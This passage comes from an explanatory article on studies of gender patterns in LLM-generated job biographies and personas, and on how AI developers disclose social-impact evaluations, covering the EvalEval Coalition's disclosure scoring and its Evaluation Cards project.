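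Mickel and colleagues are concerned with the pattern across thousands of texts, so a single biography that describes a woman as empathetic or inspiring need not be a problem. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that their interpretation could make any flattering description of women look harmful, since it treats empathy as a stereotype and inspiration as support for the meritocracy myth. They suggest that advocacy words should be equally common for men and women. That standard works well for stereotypes and the burden of diversity work, but less well for the meritocracy myth, because describing everyone as inspiring would still credit success to individual effort.

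In the preprint, the team also found that, contrary to stereotype, words about family were distinctive of men in more occupations than they were of women. The team suggested that developers might have intervened to weaken the association between women and family.

### Did developers cause the shift?

Mickel and colleagues suspect that developers also deliberately increased the number of women in generated text. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 linked more occupations with male pronouns than with female ones, and that GPT-3 tended to match men with male-dominated jobs. A reversal within a few years suggests that someone intervened. In a footnote to the preprint, the team wrote that they believed, based on personal communication, that commercial developers already knew women appeared more often. Even if developers knew about the shift, they may not have caused it, and OpenAI has not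 disclosed enough about GPT-4o-mini's training to settle the question.

The earlier results also came from different tests, many of which named a gender or offered a choice of pronouns, so the change in method could explain part of the apparent reversal.

Another possible cause is ordinary post-training, the stage at which developers turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes how this stage can reduce the variety in a model's output and lead it to portray groups one-dimensionally. A model whose output narrowed to one typical nurse would write about a woman every time, even if nobody had set a target for gender. This could explain why jobs that women already dominate became more one-sided, which an intervention aimed at balance would not be expected to cause. It explains less well why women became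 the majority in some male-dominated jobs. Developers may have intervened for those jobs while post-training narrowed the output for all jobs.

The preprint warned against using its findings as a reason to avoid bias mitigation. It recommended that developers disclose what they did and check descriptions as well as counts.

### Comparison with a later audit

All three models in the study date from 2024 and are several generations behind those now in use. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is a larger, later test of who appears, using somewhat newer models. It covers more than 1.5 million personas for 41 US occupations, generated by GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. The researchers asked each model to fill in a gender field, so they did not need to infer gender from pronouns.

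The models usually gave most personas in an occupation the same gender. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every persona the same gender, while GPT-4 did so for 99% of personas and Gemini for 89%. Similarly, the earlier study found no gender variation among nurses and secretaries. This pattern affects how to interpret "more women," because an average near 50% could come from a model that makes every nurse a woman and every electrician a man.

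The models' choice of gender mostly followed the real workforce. In 27 of 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender was the opposite of the one in US labor data, and in 20 of those the models made women the majority. Women are 23% of chefs in the data, but all four models made most chefs women. Gemini made 85% of software developers women, compared with 20% in the workforce. Truck drivers, construction workers and electricians remained strongly male, much like the manual occupations in the study by Mickel and colleagues.

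Whether women appeared too often overall depends on the calculation. A simple average across occupations put them modestly above their share of the workforce. A regression that pooled the models put them 6.1 percentage points below it in a typical occupation where women are about 36% of workers. Separate regressions for each model put women above their share for GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral, and below it for Gemini. The evidence that these models favor women is therefore stronger for particular professional jobs than for occupations in general.

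Van der Linden and colleagues were also cautious about the cause. They thought Gemini's results were consistent with Google's known efforts to increase diversity. But models from American, Chinese and French companies all exaggerated the existing gender divisions between jobs, and the researchers took this as a sign of shared influences such as training data.

The audit by Mickel and colleagues found a median pay gap of zero between men and women in the output of three of the four models. In the US, men earned a median of $7,592 more than women across the occupations with usable data. They cite an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 gave male job candidates higher salaries, so the audit's result may depend on the model or the task. Still, it shows that a model can treat men and women alike on one measure even if its descriptions of them differ on another.

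Van der Linden and colleagues did not analyze the biographies, so their audit neither confirms nor contradicts the main finding of *More of the Same*. They published the texts, however, and GPT-4's 10,000 personas per occupation would often include enough men and women for GAS(P). Someone would still have to generate matching texts with a specified gender. For DeepSeek and Mistral, the method would fail in most occupations because the personas are all one gender.

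## How AI developers report social impacts

Anyone with access to a model can test it with GAS(P), because the method uses only the text the model generates. Other social impacts are harder to study from outside. Outsiders usually can't find out how much electricity a developer used to train a model, or what it paid the people who labeled the data, unless the developer publishes the figures.

Mickel has worked on this problem through the EvalEval Coalition, short for "evaluating evaluations". The coalition has working groups for research, infrastructure and organization, and it started its latest projects with a workshop at NeurIPS 2024. The coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* gives its size as more than 500 people. Mickel has contributed to three of its projects, all led by others.

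### The framework

Solaiman and Talat's framework came out in December 2025 as a chapter in an Oxford Handbook on generative AI. It lists seven kinds of impact that researchers can evaluate in a base system:

- **Bias, stereotypes and representational harms:** how a model portrays social groups, which is what GAS(P) tests.
- **Cultural values and sensitive content:** hate speech, violent threats and material that is offensive in a particular culture.
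- **Disparate performance:** whether a model works less well for some groups or languages.
- **Environmental costs and carbon emissions:** the energy and other resources used to train and run a model.
- **Privacy and data protection:** whether a model reveals personal information from its training data.
- **Financial costs:** spending on hardware, computing and staff.
- **Data and content moderation labor:** the pay and conditions of people who label data or review harmful material.

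Five further categories cover effects on people and society: trust, inequality, concentration of authority, labor, and the wider ecosystem. These effects depend on who uses a system and for what, so nobody can evaluate them from the base system alone. Labor appears at both levels. Before releasing a model, a developer can report what it paid data labelers, but whether translators later lose work depends on how their employers use the model.

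The chapter lists Mickel as an author but does not show which parts Mickel worked on.

### Scoring developers' reports

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Reuel and colleagues used the seven base-system categories to measure what developers disclose. According to an appendix, Mickel worked on the investigation, methodology, first draft, editing and figures, while other people were responsible for the original idea, data curation and statistical analysis.

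The team collected 186 first-party release reports, each combining everything a developer published when it launched a model, and 248 sources published after release, such as papers and leaderboards. Of those 248, 211 were entirely third-party, 17 contained only developers' reports on their own models, and 20 mixed the two, although the abstract describes them all as third-party.

Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research then scored the level of detail in each category.

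| Score | What the source contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No evaluation | None |
| 1 | A vague mention | "We check for X" |
| 2 | A concrete result, with little about the method | "Our model scores X% on the Y benchmark" |
| 3 | Enough detail to understand or repeat the evaluation | A result with its data, method and limitations |

The rules for environmental and financial costs were looser. A report could get a 1 for naming the chips and the training time, since readers could estimate both from them. Two volunteers independently scored 390 of the items. They agreed exactly on 85.4% and differed by more than one point on only 3.8%, so the scores seem to depend little on who gave them.

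A high score does not mean that an evaluation was sound. A developer that ran GAS(P) and published the full method could get a 3 for bias, even though the method's word analysis covers only men and women. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that bias tests with only two genders erase non-binary people.

### The gap between developers and outsiders

First-party reporting averaged 0.77 and third-party reporting averaged 2.64, but the comparison exaggerates a real gap. The volunteers scored every release report in all seven categories, so a report that left out privacy got a zero for privacy. The team found outside sources by searching for evaluations on each topic, so an outside study of bias did not get a zero for ignoring privacy. The team also accepted outside papers only if they were peer-reviewed, and peer reviewers expect authors to describe their methods.

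In the paper's tables, about two-thirds of the scores for release reports were zeros, and the rest averaged about 1.7. Developers usually reported nothing, and when they did report something, they gave less detail than outsiders.

The next table shows how the gaps varied. The last column counts a source once for each model it tested, so a study of ten models can appear ten times.

| Category | Release reports with any information | Third-party evaluations |
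|---|---|---|
| Bias and representational harms | 33% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Disparate performance | 35% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labor | 8% | 0 |

Outsiders have partly made up for developers' silence on bias and sensitive content, but not on labor, which developers mentioned in only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%). To assess labor, an outside researcher would need to know, for instance, how many labelers worked on a model and in which countries.

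Third-party evaluators also focus on popular models. The dataset has 127 third-party evaluations of sensitive content in Google's models but only one for EuroLLM, a European academic project. Users of less popular models may have no evidence from either the developer or third parties.

Google had the highest average score of any developer for its release reports, at only 1.30 out of 3. OpenAI averaged 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51, while xAI got zero in every category for all three of its models.

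The paper discloses that some coalition members had contributed to models or evaluations in the study. Two of the coalition's hosts, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, were also among the developers scored. Hugging Face averaged 0.43 and EleutherAI 0.61, close to the average of about 0.56 for all release reports, so there is no obvious sign of favoritism. The coalition has published the scores, which lets others check them.

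### Has reporting declined?

Reuel and colleagues concluded that developers' reporting had become less detailed, especially about bias and the environment. The yearly figures below combine the paper's quarterly averages.

| Year of release | Models | All categories | Environmental costs | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.84 | 1.71 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
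| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.57 |

Some of the fall in reporting could come from new developers who never reported much, so the histories of individual developers are better evidence of a decline. Meta described its bias evaluations in detail for three early models, OPT, LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2, but mentioned them only vaguely for the most recent release in the study. The researchers saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

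In the third quarter of 2025, the last in the data, the average score across all categories rose to 0.66, from 0.28 the quarter before. Scores rose sharply for bias, sensitive content and privacy, but the quarter had only 11 models, so a few thorough reports could explain much of the change. Environmental scores kept falling, from 0.27 to 0.18. The evidence of decline is therefore strong for environmental reporting. Bias scores fell mostly before 2025 and may have stopped falling.

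Developers sometimes publish results after a model's release. Fairness results for GPT-3.5, for example, came out a year and a half later. Late results probably explain why the first-party average is 0.77, higher than the average of 0.56 for release reports alone. They are less useful to someone who had to choose a model before they were published.

The team interviewed ten people about the reasons for these gaps. Seven worked for companies or non-profits, two were academics and one worked for a civil society group, although the abstract calls them all "developer interviews". One company employee called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies stay silent to avoid looking bad. Another said that their company played down bias because of the political climate, and that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation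 forces us".

The authors recruited the interviewees through their own contacts, and ten interviews can't show how common such motives are. But the explanation fits the environmental scores. Developers had published environmental information in 2022, so they knew how to report it. Academic and non-profit developers, who usually have less money, also gave more detail about environmental impacts than companies did. Labor and privacy are different, because interviewees said these areas often lacked good evaluation methods.

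### Evaluation Cards

Even published evaluations may be hard to interpret. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, for which different testers reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general knowledge test because they had run the test differently.

In *Evaluation Cards* (June 2026), Reuel and colleagues introduced a website that collects published results and shows what information is missing. Unlike CIRCSheets, which developers fill in themselves, Evaluation Cards take most of their content automatically from existing databases. The team chose this approach because earlier forms had created extra work and few people had used them. The paper marks Mickel with a diamond, the symbol for top contributors in the ICML study, but its appendices do not state who did what.

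Leaderboards usually give a model, a benchmark and a score, such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH". Evaluation Cards place each score on a path with five levels:

| Level | Meaning | MATH example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection of benchmarks | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own data and scoring method | MATH-500 |
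| Split | A part of that test | Advanced math |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The path shows that the score comes from one version of the test, as published by the company Artificial Analysis, but it doesn't identify everything that affects a score. Elsewhere, the paper gives Artificial Analysis's score for GPT-5 on MATH-500 as 98.9%, not 99.4%, without explaining the difference. The two figures may come from different model settings, which the path doesn't record.

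Four signals supply some of this context:

- **Reproducibility** shows whether the tester published the basic settings. These include the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the maximum length of an answer.
- **Completeness** is the share of 28 fields about a benchmark that contain information, such as its purpose and limitations.
- **Provenance** identifies who reported a score, and lists known risks of using the benchmark.
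- **Comparability** flags scores for the same model and test that differ by more than five percentage points.

Researchers see a list of missing settings. Policymakers can choose a summary with sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

### What the collected results show

In the version of June 9, 2026, the abstract still gives 10 interviews and 101,843 results, while the main text gives 12 and 101,955. The larger numbers are probably correct, because an appendix lists 12 interviewees and Reuel and colleagues also use 101,955 in their online guide.

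After grouping the results by model, benchmark and metric, the team found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic reproducibility field. In 180 cases where a developer and a third party had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' results included none of the basic settings, while the third-party results included 16.6% of them on average.

These figures describe what reached the database, which may be less than what testers published. For example, a leaderboard might explain its settings on a separate page that an automated tool does not collect. The problem is clearer for completeness, where the median benchmark scored 10.7%. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching entry in the database that supplies most of this information. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with an entry averaged 93% and the others 11%. The low median therefore mostly reflects gaps in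 the coalition's source and is weak evidence that the benchmarks' creators documented them badly.

Organizations rarely repeat each other's tests. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Most of the results come from third parties rather than the models' developers. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, which test whether a model can carry out tasks with several steps, and for 0.8% on safety benchmarks. In the 181 cases where the team could compare scores from different organizations on the same metric, 51.9% differed by more than the threshold.

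### Would better records change incentives?

The EvalEval Coalition hopes that visible gaps in documentation will embarrass developers into filling them. Its *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* says that a high score with little documentation looks like a weak claim, and that most gaps take little effort to fill. It also treats any undisclosed detail as a claim "deliberately not made", which goes too far because a detail may be missing due to an oversight or a gap in the database.

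The argument is persuasive for test settings, since publishing the temperature takes almost no effort and reveals little that could hurt sales. It is less persuasive for environmental impacts, where a company may look better leaving a field blank than reporting a bad number. The company employees' accounts suggest that customers and regulators influence developers more than a public record does, though a record could help both decide what to demand.

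Evaluation Cards are also poorly suited to filling some of the gaps that the ICML study found. The format is for benchmark scores, and its published list of fields doesn't include the energy used in training or the wages of content moderators. A model could have excellent documentation on the site while its developer disclosed nothing about either. The team identified a related risk, "safetywashing", in which developers might present a high completeness score as proof that an evaluation was good. The site gives no grades or pass marks, partly for this reason.

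The project has grown since June. Its home page, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, now covers 134,652 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 78% of them lack at least one setup item. The drop from 96.5% may not reflect better reporting, because the site now checks a different list of items. Adding a batch of well-documented results would also lower the figure, even if no developer changed its behavior.

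Testers can now send results from the coalition's database to the model pages on Hugging Face, where many people choose models. Each score links to the full record, but a model's developer can hide results on the model's page. The tool so far handles four benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE and GSM8K), which all test knowledge or reasoning, not social impacts.

Most of the evidence of use comes from the coalition and its partners. For example, IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* promotes the database behind the cards, and IBM researchers helped lead that project. Two people interviewed for the paper praised the site, one for the time it saved. Neither their comments nor the growth in records shows that a developer has disclosed more because of the site.

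In the ICML paper, Reuel and colleagues proposed measures that would change incentives more directly. One is a "safe harbor", a rule that protects developers from some legal consequences when they report problems in good faith. That could help with bias and privacy, where a company may fear that its findings will be used against it. They also recommended public tools for reporting energy use, which would lower the cost for small developers. Another recommendation was for policies that require disclosure, which are probably the most promising option for moderation labor, since developers hold the information and have shown little interest in publishing it.
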